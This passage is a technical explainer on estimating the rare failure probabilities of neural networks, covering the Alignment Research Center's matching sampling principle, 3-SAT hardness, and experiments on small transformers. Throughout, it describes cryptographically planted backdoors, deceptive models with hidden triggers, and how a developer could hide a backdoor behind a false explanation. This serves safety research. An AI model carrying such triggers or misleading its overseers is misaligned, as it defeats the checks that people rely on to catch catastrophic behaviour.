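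This calculation doesn't use the network's weights. The bank only has to show that the network is wrong on at most 1 per cent of inputs, which it can do by ordinary testing. If the true error rate were higher, the chance of 8,800 correct answers in a row would be at most about 2⁻¹²⁸. With about 8,800 tests and 138 runs per answer, the bank can support a bound that direct sampling could never confirm. As with the three one-in-a-million conditions, the bank measures how often a common event happens and uses structure to infer the probability of a rare one, but here the structure is in the task rather than the network.

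The estimate now applies to the network together with the mitigator. The backdoor returns if someone runs the network alone. It also returns if someone reuses random numbers that an attacker has seen, because the attacker could then choose an x\* whose queries land on corrupted inputs.

The bound would also hold for a deceptive model, whatever cue triggered the deception, because the mitigator would compute its answer to the cue from the model's answers to random inputs. But this requires a task in which the answers to random questions determine the answer to any particular one. Alam and Saalmann list it as an open question whether natural language has this property in any meaningful way, and nobody has shown that engineering plans have it.

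## A failure tied to a random logic formula

Without a mitigator for engineering plans, anyone who wants to know the engineering assistant's failure probability has to analyse the network, which can be infeasible even if nobody has tampered with it. The Alignment Research Center describes a model M that acts catastrophically exactly when its input satisfies a logic formula F. M contains no secret key, and F can be visible in the weights.

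### Counting the solutions of a formula

F is a *3-CNF*, which joins a number of clauses with AND. Each clause joins up to three literals with OR, and a literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The center's formula has three clauses and five variables:

(x₁ OR NOT x₃ OR x₄) AND (NOT x₂ OR x₃ OR NOT x₅) AND (x₂ OR NOT x₄ OR x₅).

*3-SAT* is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of values to the variables makes such a formula true. *#3-SAT* is the problem of counting the assignments that make it true. If D sets each of the n variables by a coin toss, M's failure probability is this count divided by 2ⁿ.

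3-SAT is NP-complete, so an efficient algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check efficiently. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. Even approximating the failure probability is hard for this reason. The probability is at least 2⁻ⁿ if F has a solution and zero otherwise, so an estimator that was always right to within a factor of two would return zero only when F has no solution, and would therefore solve 3-SAT.

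The difficulty is in estimating a circuit's probability with a small relative error. Neyman (2024) notes in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* that random sampling is enough to achieve a small additive error for any circuit.

The same problem arises for neural networks because a few ReLUs can check a formula. The network represents true as 1, false as 0 and NOT x as 1 − x. For a clause with literals a, b and c, the unit max(0, 1 − a − b − c) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. An assignment satisfies F exactly when the outputs for all the clauses add up to 0.

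Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, use a similar correspondence to prove that counting a network's unsafe inputs is as hard as #3-SAT. Their exact method keeps dividing the input space until every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. For a toy network with two inputs, each rounded to two decimals, it finds 8,951 unsafe points out of 10,201, a failure probability of 87.7 per cent. They report that the method cannot handle even moderately large networks.

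These results concern the hardest cases. *On the satisfiability of random 3-SAT formulas with k-wise independent clauses* (2024) notes that modern solvers often find solutions to industrial formulas with thousands or millions of variables. Guaranteeing a result for every formula takes much more computation. The counting method in *Exploiting Independent Subformulas* (2013) achieves any chosen relative accuracy, but its running time grows like 1.514ⁿ for n variables. For 100 variables, that is about 10¹⁸ steps, compared with 10³⁰ for trying every assignment.

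So if 3-SAT is as hard as most researchers believe, no efficient estimator can guarantee relative accuracy for arbitrary weights, even when every network comes from an honest developer. With the cryptographic backdoors, a developer can also produce hard cases on purpose.

### Three clauses that are never false together

In the center's formula, each clause is false for only one of the eight settings of its three variables, so it is true with probability 7/8. The quickest estimate of the failure probability treats the clauses as independent:

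(7/8)³ = 343/512 ≈ 0.670.

The true value is 20/32, or 0.625. The estimate is too high because every pair of clauses shares a variable with opposite signs, so no two clauses can be false together. The first clause can be false only if x₃ is true, and the second only if x₃ is false. The first and third conflict over x₄ in the same way, and the second and third over both x₂ and x₅. Each clause is false on 4 of the 32 assignments, which leaves 32 − 12 = 20 that satisfy the formula.

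The center describes two ways to improve on the assumption that the clauses are independent. One calculates each clause's probability of being true when a given number of variables are true, multiplies these probabilities, and averages the products over the possible numbers of true variables. This helps if most literals have the same sign, because the clauses then tend to be true together. But this formula has five positive and four negative literals, and the estimate is still 0.670.

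The other, which Neyman's thesis sets out in detail, corrects for one variable at a time. If x₃ is true, the second clause is true, the first has two literals left and is true with probability 3/4, and the third is true with probability 7/8, which gives a product of 21/32. If x₃ is false, the first two clauses swap roles and the product is the same. Accounting for x₃ therefore lowers the estimate from 343/512 to 336/512, a reduction of 7/512. The same calculation gives the same reduction for x₂, x₄ and x₅, and none for x₁, which appears only once. Subtracting all four reductions gives 315/512, or about 0.615.

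| Method | Estimate | Implied number of satisfying assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Independent clauses | 0.670 | 21.4 |
| Adjusting for the number of true variables | 0.670 | 21.4 |
| Correcting for each variable | 0.615 | 19.7 |
| Exact count | 0.625 | 20 |

The last correction is slightly too large because the second and third clauses share two variables, so it subtracts twice for one impossible overlap. Neyman suggests adding corrections for pairs of variables. Even without them, the method explained 78 per cent of the variance in the true probabilities of 10,000 random formulas with ten variables and five clauses.

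Assuming independence can produce much larger errors than this. In *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, Wu (2025) estimates the number of valid Sudoku grids by treating the 27 rules, one for each row, column and box, as independent. The estimate is about 0.00003 grids, but the true number is about 7 × 10²¹. The main open problem in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) is whether an estimator can use such assumptions soundly without also accepting spurious arguments.

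### Right on average

The estimate of 0.670 is wrong for the center's formula but exactly right on average for a class that contains it. The class consists of the 512 possible formulas that result from keeping the variables in place and choosing the nine signs by coin tosses. For any fixed assignment, each clause is true for seven of its eight sign patterns, and the signs of different clauses are independent, so the assignment satisfies exactly (7/8)³ of the formulas. This holds for every assignment, so the average failure probability over the class is also (7/8)³, even though the clauses share variables.

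The center considers such an average a reasonable estimate if F really was drawn at random from the class, which is called the *reference class*. The calculation stays easy when the formula is large. With 300 variables and 3,000 clauses, the average failure probability is (7/8)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁷⁴. The average number of solutions is about 2 × 10⁻⁸⁴, so a random formula of this size almost certainly has no solution, which means its true failure probability is zero.

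Wu describes a conjecture by Uriel Feige that no efficient algorithm can certify most such formulas as unsatisfiable without sometimes certifying one that has a solution. The estimate of 10⁻¹⁷⁴ leaves open whether this particular formula has a solution, so it does not require certifying that the formula has none.

An estimator that is right on average may have to lack other desirable properties. For instance, the correction for each variable can produce probabilities below 0 or above 1. Neyman considers an estimator whose estimates always lie between 0 and 1 and meet two further conditions. The estimate for a formula must equal the average of the two estimates obtained by setting any one variable to true and to false, and the estimates must satisfy any linear relation between probabilities that the estimator is given a proof of.

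Suppose this estimator receives a proof that the average over all assignments and signs is (7/8)ᵏ, where k is the number of clauses, and proofs that the output is 0 whenever a given clause is false. No estimate may be negative, so every case with a false clause must get 0. Each remaining case can get at most 1, so all of them must get 1 to reach the proven average. Averaging these estimates for a particular formula gives its exact number of solutions. The estimator would therefore solve #3-SAT, so it cannot be efficient unless P = PP, which few complexity theorists expect.

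### One hidden point

The center's second example removes the formula's visible structure. A function has N possible inputs. With probability 1/2 it outputs 0 on all of them, and with probability 1/2 it outputs 1 on a single hidden input and 0 on the rest. Nobody can efficiently tell which case holds. (The center thinks that a suitable distribution over 3-CNFs would have these properties.) The failure probability is either 0 or 1/N, and the center's estimate is

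1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/N = 1/(2N).

This estimate equals the average true value, though it is never exactly right for any particular function. It also has the smallest mean squared error of any fixed answer, half that of always returning 0. Over 1,000 functions drawn in this way, the estimates add up to 500/N, and the true values typically add up to within 16/N of that.

The estimate is the same for every function, so it can't help anyone pick out those with a hidden point, just as the tiny differences between clean and backdoored networks can't help anyone pick out the backdoored ones.

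Some natural estimators can't even return 1/(2N). Suppose an estimator models the network's internal activity using only patterns that some input produces. Its answer is exact for some distribution of inputs, and is positive only if that distribution includes the hidden point. The estimator generally can't find that point, so it has to return 0.

The estimator could instead assign some probability to patterns that no input produces. But if the network checks its own activity for consistency, the estimator would predict that the check sometimes fails, when in fact it always passes. The center suggests tracking only summary figures, such as averages and correlations. These figures can be jointly impossible, as long as the estimator doesn't know of any particular contradiction.

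### When someone has chosen the formula

An estimate averaged over random formulas can be badly wrong if F was not drawn at random. For example, someone could again use 300 variables and 3,000 clauses, but pick 40 of the variables and a preferred value for each, then write every clause to contain exactly one of the 40, with the sign that makes the clause true at the preferred value. Any input with all 40 preferred values satisfies F, so the failure probability is at least 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, while the estimate for random formulas would still be 10⁻¹⁷⁴. In 10¹⁵ queries, M would cause at least 900 catastrophes on average.

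Correcting for each variable separately barely improves the estimate. If each of the 40 variables appears in 75 clauses, accounting for any one of them multiplies the estimate by about 11,000. But the method adds the corrections, so all 40 together raise the estimate to only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶⁹. Multiplying the 40 factors instead gives 2⁻⁴⁰, which is almost exactly right. Multiplying is equivalent to using a narrower reference class, the formulas that agree with F on every sign of those 40 variables. An estimator could find these variables by counting signs, because each always appears with the same sign.

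Other ways of choosing the signs leave no such trace. Suppose someone picks a secret assignment s and chooses the signs so that each clause has either one or three true literals under s. Four sign patterns do this for each clause, and one is picked at random. The assignment s then satisfies F, but each sign, and each pair of signs within a clause, is distributed like fair coin tosses, so counting signs or pairs of signs reveals nothing.

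Anyone who knows the rule that every clause must have an odd number of true literals can find s easily, because the rule gives 3,000 linear equations modulo 2 that a computer can solve by ordinary elimination. Since M fails on s, its failure probability on random inputs is at least 2⁻³⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹, which is more than 10⁸³ times the estimate for random formulas. Both figures are too small to matter on random inputs, but the author of F can submit s and make M fail every time.

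The center warns that if training chose F because it was easy to satisfy, treating F as random would give a very bad estimate, just as it would be a mistake to treat a trained network's weights as random. But training is an efficient process that uses some information to select F, so the center hopes that an equally efficient process could use the same information to estimate, starting with the estimate for random formulas and revising it as training proceeds. A later guarantee for training processes makes this idea formal. A bank that receives only the finished network cannot revise its estimate this way because it cannot follow the training.

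## Guarantees for a training process instead of for any weights

The proofs of undetectability apply to algorithms that receive only a network's weights and an input distribution. The Alignment Research Center's formal goal, the *matching sampling principle*, gives the estimator one more input, a string of bits that describes the network's structure. The center calls this string an explanation, though it need not be human-readable. The center conjectures that, with the right explanation, a mechanistic estimator can be as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation.

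### The matching sampling principle

Let M be an architecture and θ one setting of its weights. M_θ is the whole program, including the catastrophe detector, so it outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. Its input has two parts, a context c and a string x, both made of random bits. Write p for the average output over x, which is the failure probability in context c, and V for the variance of that output. The Alignment Research Center states the principle as a chain of three conditions:

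- for every architecture M there is an estimator G such that,
- for every setting of the weights θ, there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that,
- for every tolerance ε > 0, G(θ, π, c, ε) is mechanistic, takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of M_θ, and satisfies

average of (G − p)² ≤ ε² × average of V,

where both averages are over random contexts.

The right-hand side is the expected squared error of sampling. The mean of N independent runs has an expected squared error of V/N, so 1/ε² runs give ε²V. With ε = 10⁻³, the estimator may take as long as a million runs and must be as accurate as their mean.

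The contexts prevent a trivial solution in which π contains the failure probability and G copies it out. A 128-bit context has too many possible values for π to list an answer for each, so π has to contain something from which G can work the answers out.

To show why a mechanistic estimator might do as well as sampling, the center considers a circuit with 100 input bits. A simple structural argument implies that the circuit outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49 per cent. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. The center argues that a gap this large must have a cause. Several gates might share inputs, in which case π can describe the correlation. Or only ten of the input bits might matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49 per cent of their 1,024 settings. Then π can list the ten bits, and G can run the circuit on every setting of them, which takes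 about a tenth as many runs as sampling.

The circuit with ten relevant bits also shows why the center asks only that G match random sampling. If G has time for only 512 runs, it can check half the 1,024 settings and assume that the rest split evenly. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. G cannot do much better, because the 512 unchecked outputs have no pattern that an explanation could describe.

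### An explanation built during training

A short explanation is useless if nobody can find it. The center therefore has another version of the principle, the *train-and-explain guarantee*, in which the weights come from a training algorithm T. This algorithm turns a seed s, a string of random bits, into weights T(s). In ordinary training, the seed determines the starting weights and the choice of examples at each step. An explaining algorithm E turns the same seed into an explanation E(s). It can follow training step by step and extend the explanation as T builds structure into the weights. The guarantee is then:

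- for every architecture M there is an estimator G such that,
- for every training algorithm T, there is an explaining algorithm E, slower than T by at most a constant factor, such that,
- for every tolerance ε > 0, G(T(s), E(s), c, ε) is mechanistic, takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network, and satisfies

average of (G − p)² ≤ ε² × average of V,

where the averages are now over random seeds as well as random contexts. If E takes as long as T, explaining a network doubles the cost of training it, which the center considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

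The order of the conditions determines which choices may depend on others. G comes before T, so a single estimator has to work for every way of training the architecture, including dishonest ones. E comes after T, so its designer can tailor the explainer to one training algorithm and build in facts that nobody could recover from the finished weights. But E comes before s, so the designer can't tailor it to a particular unlucky network. The tolerance comes last, so the same explanation has to support both rough and precise estimates.

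Swapping "for every T" and "there is an E" would make the claim much stronger, because a single explainer E would then have to work for every training algorithm T. Even if E could read T's code, it would have to interpret any program, including an obfuscated one. The current guarantee is only that each T has a matching E, and it provides no method for finding E.

The original principle is the special case in which T and E have unlimited time. T can then search for the worst possible weights, and E for the most helpful explanation.

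### Where the attacker's secret comes from

The center states the guarantee without working out what it implies for planted backdoors, so the implications below are inferences from the definitions. They depend on where the attacker's secret comes from.

Suppose the company in the bank example plants the Fourier backdoor, and its training algorithm T draws the key ω from the seed. E receives the same seed, so it can repeat the draw and write ω into the explanation. The explanation is short enough because, with 1,000 units and a million input entries, ω contains at most a million numbers, while the frequencies contain a billion. G can then confirm the backdoor with 1,000 inner products, and no algorithm has to recover ω from the weights. Similarly, in the attack with an obfuscated pseudorandom function, if T draws the key K and the trigger x* from its seed, E can write down both.

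A signature backdoor may use the public verification key of an outsider who keeps the signing key. T's code then contains only the verification key, and the seed reveals nothing more. E can still record which units carry out the verification, and that their many small checks together test a single signature. In an earlier example, an estimator that lacked this fact overestimated the share of valid strings by a factor of 2⁵¹¹. G can use the fact to count the triggers, even though neither G nor E can produce one.

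The hardest case is a T that copies in an obfuscated component made elsewhere. Watching the training shows when the component is added but not how it works. Suppose the component makes the network fail on 1 per cent of random inputs. With a hundred thousand samples, one could estimate this rate to within about 0.03 percentage points. A mechanistic estimator is not allowed to generalise from sampled runs, so it needs an explanation of the component to match that accuracy.

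A suitable E may well exist. The component is fixed once T is fixed, so E can have the original, readable circuit built in and copy it into π. The original is smaller than its obfuscated form, and if it has a short explanation, E can include that too. But only the component's maker could write this E, because anyone else would have to undo the obfuscation. The guarantee could therefore be true without helping the bank.

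One remedy is to count the maker's work as part of training, so that T includes the obfuscator and its random numbers. An explainer that follows this longer process receives the original circuit. But this works only if someone observes the maker, and a dishonest maker has good reason to refuse.

The bank also has to know which training algorithm the company actually ran. The guarantee holds "for every T", including dishonest algorithms, but each T has its own explainer. If the company falsely claims to have trained honestly and the bank uses the explainer for honest training, the explanation will describe the tampered frequencies as ordinary noise.

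### Why undetectability does not rule out a short explanation

The proofs of undetectability show that finding a backdoor is infeasible, but a hint about it could still be short and easy to use. The factors of RSA-2048, for example, are a short hint that is easy to use but hard to find. For an obfuscated circuit, the hint can be the original circuit and the random numbers that the obfuscator used. Anyone can check this hint by running the obfuscator again and comparing its output with the obfuscated circuit.

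The estimator may not need a hint about the backdoor for ordinary inputs. Suppose the guarantee holds for honest Fourier training, with an efficient E that uses only the frequencies, the phases and the training data. If someone runs the same E on a backdoored network, the earlier argument about squared errors shows that its estimates must be almost as accurate on D, even though the explanation omits the backdoor.

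None of this shows that every network has a short explanation. The Alignment Research Center expects one because of the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. The center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which map 3n bits to 3n bits and give every input a different output.

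The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random permutation, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing such an output, so about 1,024 of them should. The chance that none does is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have this property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit always turns zeros at the end into ones.

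The conjecture is that there is an efficient verifier that takes a circuit and an advice string as input and meets two conditions: for every circuit with the property, some advice string of polynomial length makes the verifier accept, and for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes it accept.

If the figure were 100 per cent, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. The remaining 1 per cent allows the verifier to accept evidence that falls short of proof. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the others with no visible pattern. Only 2ⁿ cases then matter, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of violating the property, so the circuit has the property with probability 1/e, or about 37 per cent. The verifier must accept the unchanged bits as sufficient evidence, because for some circuits there may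 be no other evidence to give.

The center reached this version after an earlier one failed. The earlier version was about circuits that output 1 on every input, which a verifier could recognise without advice by running them on a few random inputs.

The principle allows for some coincidences that have no cause. Hilton explains that whether coincidences need an explanation depends on how many possibilities a description of a given length could pick out. For example, ten bits can specify 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being true, about ten should be true by luck, and only a much larger number would need an explanation.

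The conjecture is only that the advice exists, however hard it is to find, so an obfuscated circuit is not an obvious counterexample. The advice could again be the original circuit and the obfuscator's random numbers, together with whatever explains the original. A counterexample would be a circuit whose property has no short explanation.

Nobody has proved the conjecture, and the center thinks it probably cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics even if it is true. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger forms. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose certain wide random networks as another setting for the conjecture, because the outputs of these networks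 are nearly independent. The forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle* acknowledges that the center's confidence in its overall programme depends partly on the conjecture.

### Failure rates the guarantee does not reach

Even if a good explanation exists, the accuracy bound says very little about rare failures. Take ε = 10⁻³ and a true failure probability of 10⁻¹². The variance of a 0-or-1 output is p(1 − p), here almost exactly 10⁻¹². The permitted squared error is therefore

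ε²V ≈ 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻¹² = 10⁻¹⁸,

which is an error of 10⁻⁹. An estimator that returns 0 is off by only 10⁻¹², so it passes. An estimator that returns a figure 900 times too high passes as well.

The answer 0 has a squared error of p², and the bound permits ε²p(1 − p), so this answer passes whenever p is below about ε².

| True failure probability | Permitted error with ε = 10⁻³ | Does the answer 0 pass? |
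|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ | no |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | no |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | borderline |
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ | yes |

The guarantee constrains an estimate of 10⁻¹² only if ε is below 10⁻⁶, which allows the estimator as much time as a trillion runs take. For a backdoor that adds 2⁻¹²⁸ to the failure probability, the time allowed is about 2¹²⁸ runs. At any computationally feasible tolerance, an estimator could ignore such a backdoor and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee and the cryptographic proofs are therefore compatible, but partly because the guarantee is so weak at these rates.

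A bound averaged over seeds also allows an estimator to be badly wrong about a rare network. Suppose the detector raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of inputs for every ordinary network, but one seed in a billion produces a network that fails on every input. An estimator that always returned 1 per cent would be badly wrong about that network, yet its average squared error would be only about 10⁻⁹, within the roughly 10⁻⁸ that the bound permits when ε = 10⁻³. Running the bad network on a few sampled inputs would have exposed the failure.

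The center wants much better estimates than the guarantee requires. It expects that a mechanistic estimator able to match sampling on every network would be much more accurate than sampling on highly structured networks, such as trained ones, as long as ε is not tiny. The example of three independent conditions shows how this could happen, but the accuracy bound does not imply it. An estimator could satisfy the bound and still return 0 for Hilton's model that waits for 2032, provided the model fails rarely enough on D.

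### Taking explanations on trust

Neither version of the principle requires G to check that an explanation is true. The Alignment Research Center gives two reasons for accepting this in the train-and-explain version. One is that the estimates are already guaranteed to be accurate on average over seeds, so a developer who runs the right E does not need a separate check.

The other is that some true explanations have no short proof. Suppose T tries a million random settings of the weights and keeps the one with the most extreme average output. That output would typically be nearly five standard deviations from the mean by chance alone, with no structure to explain it. E can follow the search and record that the network is an extreme case, but it cannot prove this concisely, so G has to accept it without proof.

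The center has considered a version with explanations that G can verify. This would multiply G's running time by the size of θ. For a network with a billion weights, an estimate would take about a billion times as long, and the center doubts that this would be practical.

Trust is reasonable for developers who run both T and E themselves, but the bank gets its network from a company it may not trust. If the company also supplies the explanation, it can plant the Fourier backdoor and falsely describe the frequencies as ordinary noise, and no efficient check of the weights would expose the lie.

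As an extension of verified training, the bank could ask for a succinct proof that the company ran both algorithms on a jointly generated seed. This would keep the company from choosing ω, but it would not reveal the contents of an obfuscated component that the agreed algorithm copies in, because the bank's explainer would have nothing to record about that component.

### Results for random networks

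Most of the center's results are for problems with random parameters. These problems have no learned structure to explain, so the explanation can be empty. In one problem, the estimator receives k random directions and must estimate the probability that a random point lies on the positive side of all of them. This is also the probability that every unit in a one-layer ReLU network is active.

The center's algorithm processes the directions one at a time. It keeps a polynomial that approximates the product of all the tests so far, multiplies in the next test, and cuts the result back to a low degree. It then calculates the average of the final polynomial exactly. Keeping higher degrees gives a more accurate answer but takes longer.

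The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) extends the method to other products of random factors, including the clauses of a random 3-CNF formula. After each step, the algorithm keeps the information likely to matter most for the remaining factors. The center reports that its methods match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors, except on the permanent of a random matrix of zeros and ones (a quantity similar to the determinant), where they trail sampling by more than that. One method allows arbitrary coefficients as long as their signs are random. This result doesn't cover the formulas with a planted solution, because their signs were carefully chosen.

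*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published advance, and it covers whole networks. The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. Their weights and inputs are drawn at random from normal distributions. The method uses a particular network's weights to estimate its average output without running it.

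The algorithm does this by tracking *cumulants*, numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means of the units' activity, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how far the activity departs from a normal distribution. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the input and estimates how each layer changes them, until it has the mean of the output. In a wide network the higher orders usually matter less, so the algorithm can stop at a chosen order K. Its mean squared error then shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n grows.

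For a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues prove that the algorithm needs time proportional to n/ε², while sampling needs n²/ε². The algorithm is therefore faster by a factor of n, provided that ε shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments mostly use ReLUs. With four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions sometimes matched sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With eight hidden layers, the versions with K = 4 did worse than sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) notes that the algorithms often take longer than sampling in practice, because nobody has seriously optimised them for the hardware.

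Wu and colleagues also tested rare events, by replacing the last activation function with one that outputs 1 only above a threshold. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as it takes to draw 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling is worse than always answering 0 when the probability is below 1/5,695, which is the ε² limit again. The mechanistic estimate had a relative error of under 30 per cent at probabilities a hundred times smaller than that, or about two in a million. It still beat every other method they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller.

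So a mechanistic estimator can be informative well below ε². But the gain here comes from the regular behaviour of sums of many random terms. These networks have no learned structure, so the result does not test the center's expectation about trained networks.

### From random to trained networks

The center compares its programme to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would update the explanation each time training changes the weights. Wu and colleagues leave open the cases of trained networks and networks whose weights an adversary has chosen, and expect both to require access to the process that produced the weights.

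An early attempt at the inductive step uses a network with one very wide hidden layer. The first layer stays random, and gradient descent trains the second. Cumulant propagation is not expected to work here, because training can make high-order cumulants matter more than low-order ones. The center instead writes the network as a polynomial in its inputs and puts the coefficients in the explanation. It believes E can learn these coefficients alongside training. Turning them into an estimate requires summing an infinite series. In 2025 the center reported that it had made substantial progress on this but had not finished.

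This is the same kind of network as the one with random Fourier features, except that the Fourier network uses cosine units. The center states the problem as an average over random first layers, but the company's backdoor is a first layer that only looks random. Even a complete solution to the center's problem would need a separate argument for tampered first layers.

For deeper networks, the center's leading idea is to treat the explanation as a compressed description. The explanation would specify a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw, and an estimator for random networks could then be used. The simplest version of this idea fails because a network could begin by applying a one-way function to its own weights and use the result in later calculations. The structure that matters may then be in the result, and a compressed description of the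 weights may not reveal it.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that the center does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who has rejoined the center as executive director, says he thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, as the matching sampling principle assumes. He gives less than even odds that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, which is roughly what the time limit on E requires. He gives the center about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

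### What training "knows"

The center often says that an estimate only needs to be as good as what the model knows, or what the training process knows. David Matolcsi, who left the center after a year, objects that he never found out what this means. His example is estimating the probability that ChatGPT, given a prompt of ten random dictionary words, writes at least 100 words in reply and ends with "I want to kill you". A reply could reach that ending in many unlikely ways, and Matolcsi writes that he still cannot explain what it would mean to know as much about this probability as the training process does. He finds the standard clearer when a scheming model has itself forecast when its cue will appear, but that case leads back to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

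*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* offers a partial answer. Whenever the model learns a fact during training, the explanation should gain that fact too. If the model's plan depended on chemistry that no human knew, the estimate would still account for it.

The train-and-explain guarantee avoids the word "know" by giving E the same seed as T and about as much time, and requiring E's estimates to meet an accuracy bound. This standard is precise for failures that sampling could measure. But the reply in Matolcsi's example may be far rarer than any computationally feasible ε², in which case an estimate of 0 would satisfy the guarantee. The center hopes to do better, but it has not defined how much better an estimate must be to count as what the training process "knew".

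## Experiments on networks without cryptographic hiding

No estimator with a proven guarantee works on trained language models yet. Researchers have tested cruder estimators on these models and have also looked for backdoors produced by ordinary training without cryptography. If rare failures are hard to estimate or detect even in these networks, the theorems about backdoors are not the main obstacle in practice.

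### Rare outputs of small transformers

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton ran the most direct test of estimation in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used three small transformers (the type of network behind current language models), with one, two and four layers. Each model reads a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs the highest-scoring of 48,262 possible next tokens. A chosen target token represents the catastrophe, so the failure probability is the chance that the model outputs this token on a random input.

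The inputs came from eight distributions, each of which draws 21 to 34 tokens independently. One produces hexadecimal digits, another produces fragments of Python code that end in a colon, and a third produces "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution. They then picked up to 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimator could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would produce even the most common target less than once on average.

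Two of the estimators use importance sampling. They search for inputs that produce the target by using gradients to estimate roughly how much changing each token would raise the target's score. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) adjusts the token probabilities at each position separately. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can also find tokens that have an effect only in combination.

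The other two estimators extrapolate from the model's internal activity on random inputs, without searching for an input that produces the target. Gaussian Logit Difference fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits the activity just before the output into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then pair the first part from any run with the second part from any other, so 65,536 real runs yield about 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

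QLD needs fewer runs when the two parts contribute more evenly to the target's score. In an idealised calculation by Wu and Hilton, a one-in-a-billion target requires about 32,000 runs if the parts contribute equally and 100,000 if one part counts twice as much as the other. If only one part contributes, QLD needs a billion runs, the same as ordinary sampling.

For a true probability p and an estimate q, Wu and Hilton measure the error as

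p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is known as the Itakura–Saito loss. It is zero for a correct estimate and depends only on the ratio of p to q. An estimate ten times too high costs 1.4, and one ten times too low costs 6.7. An estimate of zero would cost infinitely much, so Wu and Hilton first adjust each method's estimates with a fitted formula that raises zeros to a small positive number. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions.

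| Estimator | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant answer | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant answer represents ordinary sampling, which would return zero for almost every target. Both importance-sampling methods beat both extrapolation methods on average at every model size, but neither was very accurate. An estimator that was always eleven times too high, or always about four times too low, would also score 1.48. Results also varied between distributions. On Spanish text, for example, QLD did better than MHIS in all three models.

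### Why searching for inputs won

The benchmark favoured search. Random sampling had to produce a token at least five times in 4.3 billion runs before it could be a target, so every target had inputs that a search might find. Gradients also guided the search, because changing one input token usually changes the target's score a little.

QLD's main weakness was its assumption of independence. When Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples than the budget allowed, its results improved but levelled off at a loss still worse than importance sampling's. But QLD can reuse the same runs for every target, while importance sampling has to start again for each one.

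Importance sampling would return an estimate of zero for a signature backdoor, because no feasible search finds a trigger. Changing one bit of an invalid signature gives no useful information about whether it is closer to a valid one. Training the model to lower this estimate would not help either, because with importance sampling this amounts to ordinary adversarial training, which also needs failing inputs.

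The Alignment Research Center is more interested in extrapolation for this reason, but QLD does not solve the problem because it can only recombine activity that its samples contain. If the circuit that recognises a trigger is inactive in all 65,536 runs, that circuit adds nothing to the estimate. The center's cumulant method for random networks needs no samples, but nobody has yet extended it to trained transformers.

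### Estimates of zero

Importance sampling can fail even when the inputs exist and no cryptography protects them. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested the same models and distributions as the original study and found that both importance-sampling methods often return zero for the rarest targets. The original study's fitted adjustment partly corrects for this, but fitting it requires the true probabilities, which are unavailable in real applications. Parulekar and Liu instead score the unadjusted estimates with a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. A setting controls how much more the loss penalizes underestimates than overestimates.

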